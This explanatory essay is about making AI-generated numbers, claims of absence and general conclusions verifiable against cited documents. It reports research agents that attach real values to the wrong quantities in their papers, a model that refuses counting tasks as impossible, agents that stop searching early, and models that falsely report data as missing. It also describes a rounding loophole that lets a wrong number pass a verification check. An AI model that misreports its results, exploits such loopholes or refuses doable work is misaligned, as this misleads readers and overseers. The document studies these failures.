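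## Numbers calculated from documents

The three repair costs in R3 add up to 165,000 euros. The resident asked for this total, which does not appear in any record. A computer can easily add the amounts, but it is harder to pick the right ones, apply the formula that the question requires and leave nothing out.

How much a reader must check depends on what goes into the number.

| Task | Example | What the reader has to check |
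|---|---|---|
| Copying a number | The cost of repairs in 2024 | The value, its unit, and whether the source gives it for repairs and for 2024 |
| Calculating from a few cited numbers | The total for 2023 to 2025 | The same for every input, whether the units and periods match, and the formula |
| Aggregating a whole table | The total of a table listing 200 repairs | The units, periods and formula, and whether the program used every relevant row and skipped the subtotals |
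| Counting over a corpus | The number of inspection reports that mention cracks | Whether the system found every report, judged each one correctly and counted none twice |

A reader can check a calculation that uses a few numbers by looking up each one. Most readers won't look up 200 rows, but they can check the rule that selected them, such as "all rows dated 2024, without subtotals". Counting documents in a corpus is harder to verify because a model must first read each one and decide whether it belongs in the count.

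### A citation format for calculations

A calculated answer can be almost as easy to check as a quotation if the system links each input to its own span and prints the formula. For the repair costs, the citation could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input *a* | 40,000 euros, from R3: "Repairs cost 40,000 euros in 2023" |
| Input *b* | 70,000 euros, from R3: "70,000 euros in 2024" |
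| Input *c* | 55,000 euros, from R3: "55,000 euros in 2025" |
| Total | *a* + *b* + *c* = 165,000 euros |
| Mean per year | (*a* + *b* + *c*) / 3 = 55,000 euros |
| Rise from 2023 to 2024 | (*b* − *a*) / *a* = 75% |
| Scope | 2023 to 2025; R3 does not specify whether 2025 is complete |

A program can confirm that each span occurs in R3, that each input matches its span, and that the formula gives the printed result. The reader then has to judge only the formula and the scope. Showing the formula matters most for percentages. Costs rose by 30,000 euros from 2023 to 2024, which is 75% of the 2023 cost but 43% of the 2024 cost. A reader who saw only the inputs and "43%" might not notice that the increase was divided by the 2024 cost instead of the 2023 cost.

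The mean shows why the program has to recompute the answer instead of searching for it. The mean happens to equal the 2025 cost, 55,000 euros, so a string comparison would find "55,000 euros" in R3 and accept the mean as a quotation, although R3 gives that amount as the 2025 cost. If a clerk corrected the 2025 cost to 58,000 euros, the mean would become 56,000 euros and the match would disappear.

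### When a correct total misleads

Suppose the clerk wrote R3 at the end of September 2025. The sum of 165,000 euros then covers only spending up to that date, and a system that presents it as the cost of three full years understates that cost. Comparing the yearly totals produces a worse error. Monthly spending on repairs rose from about 5,800 euros in 2024 to about 6,100 in 2025 (55,000 euros over nine months), but the totals show a 21% fall.

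Price changes can also make spending figures misleading. If the same work became 10% more expensive each year, the 2023 repairs would have cost 48,400 euros at 2025 prices and the 2024 repairs 77,000. The total would be 180,400 euros, and the rise from 2023 to 2024 would shrink from 75% to 59%. The town did pay 165,000 euros, but 180,400 is a better measure of how much work it bought. To calculate the higher figure, a system would need a record of prices, which the town's file doesn't contain.

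Checking the arithmetic again would reveal neither problem. The scope line in the citation is there to make the reader ask about them.

### Letting a program do the arithmetic

Language models can make mistakes when they calculate as they write, particularly over several steps. Many systems therefore have the model write a short program, which ordinary software runs on values taken from the document.

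*ASTRA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates numbers from tables with several layers of headings. A column headed "Percent" means little without the heading "Yukon" above it, so the model first combines the two into "Yukon-Percent". It then arranges the table as a tree in which each value sits under its full set of headings. For tables with a lot of text, it writes only cell addresses such as C7, and a script fetches the contents. To answer a question, the model uses an outline of the tree to write code that selects and combines values. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again.

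This correction loop catches only errors that stop the program. It misses code that runs but adds up the wrong column, for example because the model misunderstood a heading. As a partial safeguard, ASTRA also has the model answer by reading the tree as text, and a second model chooses between the two answers when they differ. On SSTQA, a set of questions about irregular tables, reading the tree gave the correct answer 79.8% of the time and code 75.3%. The underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, got 63.2% when it received the tables in an ordinary text format. Guo and colleagues attribute the advantage of reading to questions that depend on the meaning of the text, so the result does not show that models calculate better than programs.

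A program can also test a calculated claim that someone has already written. Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *TABVER*, give the example of a claim that the population of Ortegal, a district in Spain, was "larger than 12,000" in 2018. TabVer checks this in four steps:

1. A language model turns the phrase into a question: what was the total population of Ortegal in 2018?
2. The model picks out the relevant cells, 3,945, 1,126, 1,363 and 5,804, and the function to apply to them.
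3. The result becomes an arithmetic expression, "SUM 12,238", which consists of the function's name and its value.
4. A trained model decides how the expression relates to "larger than 12,000". Fixed rules combine this with the decisions about the rest of the claim into a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information.

The available functions are count, sum, difference, average, minimum, maximum and comparison, plus a copy function for numbers that need no calculation. Functions can be nested, but the expression names only the last one. A sum of several averages would appear as a sum, so a reader would need the model's full working to check it.

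The fourth step is necessary because numbers in ordinary language are often inexact. A table that gives 99 goals supports "about a hundred goals". Whether a table that gives 101 supports "a hundred goals" depends on how precise the context is. People would accept that claim more readily than "101 goals" for a table that gives 100, because nobody expects 101 to be a rounded figure. TabVer learns these distinctions from examples. With 64 training examples, it judged 71.4% of claims about Wikipedia tables correctly, 3.4 percentage points more than the best competing system. It misjudged the rest even though its arithmetic was exact.

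### Tying displayed numbers to data

A system can calculate the right number and then write down a different one. To prevent this, the model can write a reference to the number instead of the number itself. In SymGen, a method by Hennigen and colleagues, the model mixes ordinary text with references to the data. For R3, the model might write "Repairs cost {cost_2024} euros in 2024", and a program would replace the reference with 70,000.

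Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, acknowledges that such references make answers easier to check by hand, but objects that a fabricated number can still look valid. Solatorio proposes a check just before the number is displayed. A database supplies each value with an identifier and a description of its quantity, country, year and unit. The model must put that identifier in a tag around the number it writes. The display program looks up the identifier and compares the two values, then marks the number as verified if they agree or adds a warning if they don't. A number without a tag gets no mark. Since the display program adds the marks, the model cannot fake one by writing a tick into its answer.

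The operator decides how closely the numbers must agree. In one example, the World Bank's value for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 was 5.69201612823412%, and the program flagged the model's 5.69% because the rule required an exact match. Other rules allow rounding, abbreviations such as "K" for thousand, or a margin of error if the sentence contains a word like "about". The published rounding rule has a flaw because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the policy is to round to whole numbers, a model can write 6.4% for a true value of 5.7% and pass, since both round to 6. A safer rule would round only the database value and require the displayed number to equal the result.

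The program also doesn't check the sentence around the number. Suppose the three repair costs had identifiers and the model wrote that repairs cost "55,000 euros a year on average", with the identifier for 2025. The number would get its mark because it matches the database entry, even though that entry is not an average. A reader who opened the entry could see this, but many would probably trust the mark. Solatorio warns that users may think the mark guarantees more than the number.

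Solatorio leaves ratios and totals to future work and reports no measurements of how reliably models use the tags. The proposed extension would verify a calculation by applying a fixed function to verified values. A tag for the total would list the three identifiers and the word "sum", much like the citation format above.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong quantity

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied how often AI research agents make this kind of error in their papers. They used a public benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each ran experiments on 15 open scientific problems and wrote papers about them. The benchmark includes the agents' files as well as the papers, so the researchers could look for the source of each reported number.

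The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. Of these, 158 had a proper source in the files, 47 appeared there only as the value of something else, and 6 did not appear at all. The researchers deliberately included many numbers that their software had been able to trace, so these counts do not give the overall error rate. Their weighted figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the reported results lacked a proper source. By the same weighting, 81% of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files as the value of something else.

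| Reported in the paper | Where the number occurs in the files |
|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the method it was competing against |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| A relative error of 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A multiplier of 1.57 for extra quantum operations | A log entry recording that one step took 1.57 seconds |

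Such mistakes are easy to make because an experiment can leave thousands of values in its files, many of them identical. The value 0.1000 occurred 24 times in one agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think most errors would disappear if agents inserted values directly from the result files instead of retyping them.

They conclude that agents in this benchmark mostly misreported real results and seldom reported numbers with no source. That conclusion is less secure than the counts suggest. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers to create values that were certainly wrong, 88% of these still matched something in the files, so an invented number could easily have ended up among the 47. For example, the agent that reported the multiplier of 1.57 presumably didn't copy it from a timer. However, the researchers found only a few such matches with unrelated entries. The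 other patterns involve closely related quantities, as one would expect if the agents had mixed up real results.

Checking that a number occurs in the files is nearly useless, since this test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers' own program compares the words around a number in the paper with the name of each matching entry. For instance, it accepted an entropy of "0.8749 bits" because the files contained 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". The program then tries ten neighbouring values and certifies the original number only if it fits the context better than all of them.

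Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 had a proper source. But it certified only about a third of all properly sourced numbers, so the lack of a certificate is not a sign of error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, recognised almost all the properly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. The two annotators belonged to the research team, and all the papers came from one benchmark, so these rates may not hold elsewhere.

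The same check also applies to copying errors made by people. Shin, Xie and Albanie (2023) built a test for software that compares the tables in a scientific paper with the tables in the papers it cites. They counted two cells as a match only if the values agreed and the row and column headings gave them the same meaning.

### Counting over long documents

The main problem with totals over a whole collection is that the model loses track of the count. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this with two sets of questions. The synthetic set uses many short texts, each with a date and a user number. The model might have to find how many are spam, or whether one category became more common after a certain date. The other set uses transcripts of a show in which people play the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* for hours at a time. Its questions are about dice rolls and spells,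 which fans of the show had already counted by hand.

A wrong count still earns partial credit, with 0.75 points for being off by one and 0.24 for being off by five. Even so, most models scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), about the length of a novel.

When the researchers supplied the correct category for every short text, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so recognising the categories was not the main difficulty. The models still had to find the relevant items and count them, which programs do well. A better design for such material would have the model label one text at a time and a program count the labels. Bertsch and colleagues accept that this could work for their synthetic questions, but point out that people usually just upload a file and ask. The categories were also deliberately easy to recognise, and real collections may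 contain many borderline cases.

Conversation is harder to split into items. Players may discuss a single spell over many turns, mention it again much later, or revise what happened, so a system that looks at each passage separately could count the same spell twice. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when an agent let it search the transcripts and run code than when it read them in full. A search that returns the 20 most relevant passages is useful for finding a fact, but is not enough to count 300 items.

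With inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer 45% of the synthetic questions because it reached its output limit first. GPT-5.2 often refused, calling the task impossible. It attempted 32% of the questions and answered 52.8% of those correctly, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and answered 44.5% of those correctly. Bertsch and colleagues count the refusals as a weakness, since GPT-5 answered more of all the questions correctly (37% against 17%). But GPT-5 also answered 46% of all the questions wrongly, compared with 15% for GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 may be the safer choice for someone who can't check the count.

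These models date from 2025, and current ones may do considerably better. A count would still be hard to trust without a list of every item counted. The system should give the reader that list, with the span that led it to include each item, so that the reader can check a sample. The list cannot show items that the system never found, and any claim that nothing was missed has the same problem.

### Where "ordinary" arithmetic ends

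Some evaluations of citations now explicitly allow calculation. *AttriSwarm* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a system that answers questions from several document pages and marks the regions that support each answer. In its evaluation, a language model judged whether those regions were sufficient, following instructions that include the rule "Ordinary arithmetic is allowed. Missing context is not support." Under this rule, R3 supports the total of 165,000 euros but not the claim that repairs are getting cheaper, because the record doesn't show whether 2025 is complete.

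The published prompt does not define "ordinary". The number of choices a calculation requires is a better limit than its mathematical difficulty, since a program can take a square root as reliably as it can add. Suppose the resident asks for the average annual growth in repair costs. Costs rose by 75% in the first year and fell by 21.4% in the second, and the mean of those two changes is 26.8%. But the constant yearly rate that takes costs from 40,000 to 55,000 euros in two years is 17.3%. Both calculations are short and use only R3. The second is usually what people mean by average growth, but if a system prints either figure without its formula, the reader cannot tell which calculation it chose.

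Zhao and colleagues also require the questions in their dataset to compare, subtract or aggregate values only when the metrics, units and settings are compatible. In one of their examples, two papers report the same performance measure for the same method on the same data, as 0.0929 and 0.0971. If the experiments differed, the average of the two values may not describe either experiment. Pooling the results of separate studies raises this problem on a larger scale.

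These limits suggest defining a calculation as ordinary if every input is a cited number, the inputs measure the same kind of thing, and the question leaves no real choice of formula. The total, the mean and the 75% rise qualify, as they probably would under Wikipedia's exception for routine calculations. Average growth qualifies once the system states which definition it used. The total at 2025 prices does not qualify, because the 10% price increase comes from outside the records. An estimate for the whole of 2025 does not qualify either, because it assumes the town spends evenly through the year.

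## Saying that the sources do not mention something

If the resident asks whether Holt renewed the licence and the system finds nothing about a renewal, it has no sentence to quote. It could still make any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Applied to Holt | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| This passage does not mention it | R2 does not mention a renewal | Words in R2 about a renewal |
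| No document in the collection mentions it | Nothing in the town's file mentions a renewal | A letter that the search missed |
| It is not so | Holt did not renew the licence | A renewal that nobody filed |

A reader can check the first claim by reading one sentence, but has to go through the whole collection to check the second. The third is about Holt, not the documents, so it can be false even if someone has read every page in the file.

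These claims are easy to confuse when a system works from retrieved passages. Suppose it retrieves ten passages, none of which mentions a renewal, and the model writes "Holt did not renew the licence". The model has gone from the first claim to the third, although most of the file was not in the prompt.

Sometimes a source contains a statement that rules a fact out, so the system doesn't have to rely on the sources not mentioning it. For example, register entry R6 lists Holt's licence as "expired since 31 January 2025". If the clerk wrote this after the inspection, it supports the claim that Holt had not renewed the licence before the inspection, and the system can quote it like any other sentence. It makes sense to look for such a statement first.

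Treating "not mentioned" as "false" can greatly change a result. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Another model then checked claims from the articles and labelled each one supported, refuted or, if the evidence did not settle it, insufficient. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of GPT-5 mini's claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were insufficient. Its error rate would be almost a third if every unsupported claim counted as false, but about 2% if the insufficient claims were left out.

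In this comparison, "insufficient" is a claim of the first kind, because the checking model saw only the Wikipedia article about the subject, and the answer could be in another article. The model also had some trouble telling claims the article didn't mention from claims it contradicted. In a balanced sample of 99 verdicts, the model labelled 33 claims as refuted, but a human annotator labelled only 24 that way.

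### When a missing entry means "no"

Database designers have long had a rule that a system should treat a fact as false if it cannot be proved from the database. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) calls this the closed-world assumption. Its example is an airline database that lists every flight with the cities it connects. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, the user can conclude that the flight does not connect those cities.

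Under the opposite rule, the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the question open. Reiter shows the difference with a table of four teachers and three students. There are twelve possible pairs, and the table lists the four in which the teacher teaches the student. An open-world system cannot identify anyone who does not teach student B, because the table contains no negative facts. A closed-world system returns the two teachers who have no entry for B. Designers could get the same answer from an open-world system by adding the eight negative facts, but in a realistic database negative facts would far outnumber positive ones.

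Reiter stresses that the closed-world assumption, though convenient, presumes total knowledge of the domain. If the school did not know whether a certain teacher taught a certain student, the missing entry would no longer mean "no". The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* likewise requires the database to cover, for each kind of statement, all the cases in which the statement is true.

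A licence register can meet this condition. If a renewal takes effect only when a clerk enters it, a register with no renewal entry for Holt shows that Holt did not renew, provided the register is up to date and lists Holt under the expected name. A news archive cannot meet it, because newspapers hardly ever report that an inspector has renewed a licence. The town's file may or may not meet it, because the system cannot tell from R1 to R5 whether clerks normally put renewals there. Someone who knows the archive has to supply that information.

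A source can also be complete for one kind of fact but not another. The register may list every licence but omit most of the reasons why licences lapsed. A designer should therefore apply the closed-world assumption only to named types of fact in named sources, not to a whole document collection.

The closed-world rule can also produce contradictions when applied to ordinary prose. Suppose a document records that either Holt or a colleague signed a form, without specifying which. Nobody can prove that Holt signed, so the rule makes that claim false. The same applies to the colleague, and the two conclusions together contradict the document. Reiter summarizes, without proofs, the cases where this cannot happen, including databases made up only of plain facts and rules that lead to a single conclusion. Reports and letters are not limited to facts and rules of this kind.

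### How much silence is worth

Most collections are neither complete nor useless, and for these the question is how much a missing mention should change the reader's mind. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let *p* be the probability that Holt renewed, before anyone looks at the sources, and let *m* be the probability that the sources would mention a renewal if one had taken place. Assume that no source mentions a renewal that did not happen. Then:

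*P*(renewed | no mention) = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)]

The formula is easier to follow with a group of people. If 1,000 inspectors' licences ran out and 300 of them renewed, *p* is 0.30. A register that records 90% of renewals would include 270 and miss 30. That leaves 730 inspectors with no renewal in the register, of whom 30 (4.1%) did renew. A news archive that covers 20% of renewals would include 60 and miss 240. That leaves 940 inspectors with no renewal in the archive, of whom 240 (25.5%) did renew. Finding no renewal in the register is therefore strong evidence that an inspector did not renew, but finding none in the archive only lowers the probability of renewal from 30% to 25.5%.

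| Probability of renewal beforehand | Chance that the system would find a real renewal | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 4.1% |
| 30% | 54% | 16.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 25.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 28.6% |

The second row shows the effect of a weak search. If the register records 90% of renewals but the system finds only 60% of the relevant entries, it would find a real renewal 54% of the time, and finding nothing would leave a 16.5% probability that there was a renewal. In practice *m* always combines the chance that the source records the fact with the chance that the search finds the record, and a designer can improve only the search.

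The last row may be more realistic for Holt. Working inspectors usually renew their licences, so a starting probability of 80% is plausible. If a register that is 90% complete has no entry for Holt, the probability that Holt renewed is still almost 29%, which is too high to state flatly that Holt was unlicensed.

The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong if taken literally. If the sources would be more likely to mention a renewal had it happened, their silence is some evidence that it didn't. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains that the strength of such evidence depends on how likely the cause is to produce the observation. Fossils rarely form, so a gap in the fossil record is very weak evidence that a species never existed.

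Logic textbooks have traditionally treated such reasoning as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. A stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that some versions are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. *A bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) attributes the problem to the content of those examples, not their form. The ghost argument and the argument from the licence register have much the same form. But a missing register entry is far more likely if Holt did not renew, whereas nobody would expect a disproof of ghosts whether or not they exist.

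Courts sometimes have to decide even when the evidence is too thin to estimate a probability. *On the Absence of Evidence* (Tuzet, 2015) distinguishes two conclusions that a missing piece of evidence can justify in a trial: that something is plausibly true, or that the court should take it as true because a legal presumption applies. For example, a town could presume that an inspector is unlicensed unless the register shows a current licence. If the register shows none for Holt, a system could cite the rule and the register to conclude that the town must treat Holt as unlicensed. It would be a mistake to report this as a finding that Holt never renewed.

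### What a system can show in place of a quotation

No span supports the claim that a collection does not mention something, but the system can give the reader a record of the search. Suppose that the town's records belong to an archive of 2,000 documents. The record might look like this, again with invented details:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No readable document in the archive mentions a renewal of Holt's licence |
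| Documents | 2,000, dated up to 1 June 2025; the software could not read 12 scanned letters |
| Queries | "Holt" with "licence", "renew", "extend" or "reissue" |
| Read in full | All 45 documents that contain the name "Holt" |
| Nearest passages | R2, and a letter of January 2025 reminding Holt to renew |

The list of documents defines what the claim covers. Here it shows that 12 letters were unread, any of which could confirm the renewal. The queries show which wordings the system tried. A reader who knows that the town calls its licences "permits" would notice that the queries left out that word. The nearest passages are the closest thing to a quotation, because they show that the search reached the right part of the archive. If the best matches had been about fishing licences, the reader would have good reason to distrust the result.

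Reading every document is more reliable than searching. The model answers the same narrow question about each one ("Does this mention a renewal of Holt's licence?"), and a program collects the answers. To save time, the model can read only the documents that contain Holt's name, as in the table, but this misses a letter that refers to Holt only as "the inspector". Even a complete reading depends on the model's ability to recognise a mention.

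If a collection is too large to read, the system can read a random sample. If a share *p* of the documents mention something, the chance that none of 300 randomly chosen documents mentions it is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is just under 1%. Statisticians approximate this calculation with the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on *p* at about 3/*n* when none of *n* sampled documents mentions it. For 300 documents, the bound is 1%.

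That bound supports "few documents mention this" but not "no document mentions this". In an archive of 100,000 documents, 1% is 1,000 documents. If only one document in the archive recorded Holt's renewal, a sample of 300 would have a 0.3% chance of including it. The bound also assumes that whoever reads the sample finds every mention. If a model finds only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 1.25%.

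Sampling therefore works well for a question such as whether inspectors in the region often work without a licence, but poorly for the question about Holt.

### Letting an opponent look for a counterexample

Menick and colleagues suggested debate with an opposing system for negative claims, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher. A successful refutation is easy to check. If the opponent finds a letter confirming Holt's renewal, it can quote the letter, and the reader needs no search record. A failed attempt is much harder to interpret, because the reader again has only a search that found nothing. Its value depends on *m*, which is now the chance that the opponent would have found a counterexample if there were one. If there is a 20% chance that the archive contains a counterexample, and the opponent would find it 80% of the time, a failed attempt lowers the chance that one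 exists to just under 5%. An opponent that uses the same search software and queries as the first system adds almost nothing, since both will miss the same letter.

Designers could estimate *m* by hiding known counterexamples in the collection and counting how many the opponent finds. The hidden documents would have to resemble real ones, or the opponent's score would be too high.

The claim about presidents also shows how much a system can establish from ordinary sources without debate. There have been fewer than fifty presidents, so the system can check them one at a time. It can rule out those who died before the field of AI existed by quoting their dates of death. For the others, it can check full biographies, which would almost certainly mention a career in AI research. This replaces one broad argument from silence with a narrower, stronger one for each remaining president. Debate is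 more useful when nobody can list all the cases to check, though the opponent's chance of finding a counterexample is also hardest to estimate in those cases.

### AbsenceBench

All these methods rely on a model to detect that something is missing, and *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that models were surprisingly bad at this. In each test, a model receives an original text and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, and it must list the deleted lines. The 4,302 items consist of poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. Together, the two versions average about 5,000 tokens, which is short by current standards.

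The table gives the F1 scores of five models.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Three models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones in the same kind of text. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter*, the models scored close to 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. When the researchers deleted lines instead, the models scored between 30.2% and 73.5% on the poems and between 29.0% and 35.7% on the code. Some of this gap probably comes from the choice of insertions, since lines from a novel stand out in code.

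Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because a deleted line leaves nothing for the attention mechanism to attend to. To test this, they put the marker "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. The paper's headline gain of 35.7% is relative and includes results for a second, less effective marker made of underlines. The first marker alone gave a relative gain of 41.9%, or about 18 percentage points.

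This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the marker also makes the task easier in another way. A model given a marker can look up the line at that place in the original instead of comparing the two texts throughout. Even with this help, none of the three models scored above 65% on the code changes.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well score higher. This particular task doesn't require a model, since a simple program can compare two texts line by line. It is harder, and more common, to have to notice that something is missing from a document when no complete copy exists for comparison.

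### Missing facts in clinical notes

Some doctors, for example, now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. In three published audits, between 54% and 86.3% of the errors in such notes were omissions. Companies often check the notes with a second model, a judge that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these judges notice when a fact is missing.

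They repaired 98 notes from public collections and added others so that each note matched a checked list of facts from its transcript. They then removed, added or altered one fact in a note. Removing a fact was harder than they expected. When they tried to delete every trace, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or because the note no longer read naturally. Anyone checking whether a document omits a fact faces a similar difficulty, because the document can mention it in an unexpected place.

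Eight versions of a judge scored 293 notes with an omission and 202 with an added or altered fact, along with the correct version of each note. Guessing would give the flawed version the lower score in half the pairs. Counting ties as half, the judges ranked 79% to 94% of pairs correctly for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

Fox and colleagues then tried to improve the judges in five ways. They told the judges to check for completeness, changed the form of the answer, asked eight times instead of once, reworded the instructions, and used software to search for a better prompt. None of these changes produced a judge that caught omissions without raising too many false alarms. Judges that had to answer yes or no about completeness caught about 42% of the flawed notes at best, but they also rejected 32% of the correct ones.

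Two other methods worked better. Both replace the open question "Is anything missing?" with a list of narrow ones. In the first, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The system then removes weak entries, grades the rest by importance, and checks whether each fact is in the note. It flags the note if a critical fact is absent. The second method uses a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and check them one by one. The prompt search had already produced this prompt, but the model couldn't reason at enough length to follow it until the researchers raised the limit.

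| Method | Flawed notes caught | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best scoring judge, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists the facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate checks cost about ten times as much per note, but each flag identifies the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin. The single prompt returns only a score below 10, so the doctor has to find out why.

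How the system uses the answers also matters. In a smaller test, averaging the results for all the facts caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false alarm rate. Each note has about 38 facts, so one missing fact barely changes the average.

The list alone accounted for only part of the improvement. When an ordinary judge received the list but still gave one overall score, it ranked 63% of the omission pairs correctly, up from 57%. Giving a separate verdict on each fact raised this to 79%. Without a list, the ordinary judge reached 67% when it was allowed to reason at length. The eight judges had run without reasoning, so their results understate what the same model can do.

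The two repairs warrant caution. The researchers chose the rules for flagging a note after seeing some of the results, and they built the test notes by listing facts, much as the better methods do. A doctor reviewed ten disagreements without knowing which method had given which verdict and sided with the separate checks in all ten, but that doctor was one of the paper's authors. On real notes from commercial scribes, the single prompt needed a new threshold because it gave a perfect score to only 55.8% of the notes without a confirmed error. Both methods still missed most omissions.

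The same approach would help with claims of absence in other documents. To answer an open-ended question like "Is Holt's file complete?", a system would do better to list what a complete file contains, such as the original licence, each renewal and each inspection report, and look for each item separately.

### Data wrongly reported as missing

A model that has to report gaps may also report gaps that do not exist. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studied reports that language models wrote for doctors about a patient's risk of Alzheimer's disease. A separate model predicted the risk from brain scans, spinal fluid tests, genetic data and other information. The study hid some of these data in most cases, so that it was known whether each report should mention missing data.

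Three small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) often made the expected error. They acknowledged only 48% of the gaps when nothing in the prompt pointed out that data were missing, and 88% when the prompt named the missing data and told the models to mention the gaps. One report even presented a patient's missing scans and tests as reassuring negative results. Going from "we have no result" to "the result was normal" is the same mistake as going from the first claim about Holt to the third.

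Kamalov had a sample of reports annotated, and some made the opposite error of stating that data were unavailable although the model had received them. A program then searched all 38,400 reports from the small models for such statements and found 141. The error was more common where no data were missing (3.0% of 2,400 reports) than where some were (0.19%). The instruction to name missing data seems to have encouraged it, since reports written with that instruction had the highest rate.

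None of the 141 came from reports in which the model filled in a template with a field for unavailable data. Half of the 2,400 reports used such a template, so the rate among the free-prose reports was about 6%. All these rates are minimums because the program may have missed some cases. The error was also rarer in the larger of the three models. The study gives no rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the only commercial model it tested.

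The template probably works better because it lets the model enter "none". Without that option, an instruction to state what is missing suggests that something is missing. A system that answers questions from documents could use the same kind of field, and a program could compare each entry with the list of documents the model received. This would catch false claims that a document is missing, but not false claims about what a document leaves out.

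## General conclusions drawn from many sources

The resident's last question was whether the town's bridges are cracking. R4 and R5 report cracks in two bridges, but we don't know how many the town has. The two records would show cracks in most of the bridges if there are three, but in only 5% if there are forty.

Claims about research often go further than their citations support. A system may write "most studies find that the treatment works" and cite two studies. These show that some studies found this, but they establish "most" only if no more than three studies exist.

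### What "most studies find" claims

To check a claim of this kind, a reader needs to know four things.

| Part | For studies | For the bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Which studies the claim is about | All the town's bridges, or only its road bridges |
| Selection | How the system came to read these studies | Why engineers inspected these two bridges |
| Standard | What counts as finding that the treatment works | Whether a crack in the paint counts |
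| Quantifier | How many studies must meet the standard | "Some", "most" or "all" |

The quantifier determines how much evidence the claim needs. "At least one bridge has cracks" follows from R4 alone. "Most" requires knowing the total number of bridges, and "all" requires a record for every one. "The town's bridges have cracks" has no quantifier, so one reader may take it to mean a few bridges and another nearly all of them.

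How the two bridges were chosen matters because any conclusion about the rest is an induction from those two. Suppose the town has forty bridges and half of them have cracks. If engineers pick two at random, there is a 24% chance that both have cracks, so finding cracks in both is modest evidence that the problem is common. If engineers inspect only bridges where a driver has reported a crack, R4 and R5 provide almost no evidence about the other 38.

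### Nine studies out of twelve, or seventeen out of forty

Suppose that 40 studies have tested a treatment and 17 of them (42.5%) favour it. A system retrieves 12 of the 40, finds that 9 favour the treatment, and reports that most studies (75%) do. All nine citations are accurate, but the claim is false because only 8 of the 28 studies that the system did not retrieve favour the treatment.

Bad luck would rarely cause such a large gap. If the system had picked 12 of the 40 studies at random, it would have had about a 0.9% chance of getting nine or more favourable ones. But search software ranks studies instead of drawing them at random. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers scientific questions from 45 million papers. One of its three searches keeps the ten most cited papers for each set of keywords, and its final ranking also uses citation counts.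 Favouring highly cited papers is a reasonable way to find useful passages, but if researchers cite favourable studies more often, it will also make the evidence look more favourable than it is.

Research agents can add their own bias. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that stop searching before they have all the evidence, often in tasks that require a complete list or a count. When sources conflict, some agents rely on the ones they found first.

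Nine of the 12 retrieved studies favour the treatment, but the other 28 could all be unfavourable or all favourable, so the share among all 40 could be anywhere from 22.5% to 92.5%. Nine favourable studies are a majority only if there are 17 or fewer studies in total. A system that doesn't know the total can still report that 9 of the 12 studies it retrieved favour the treatment, which is true and easy to check.

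### Counting studies and pooling their results

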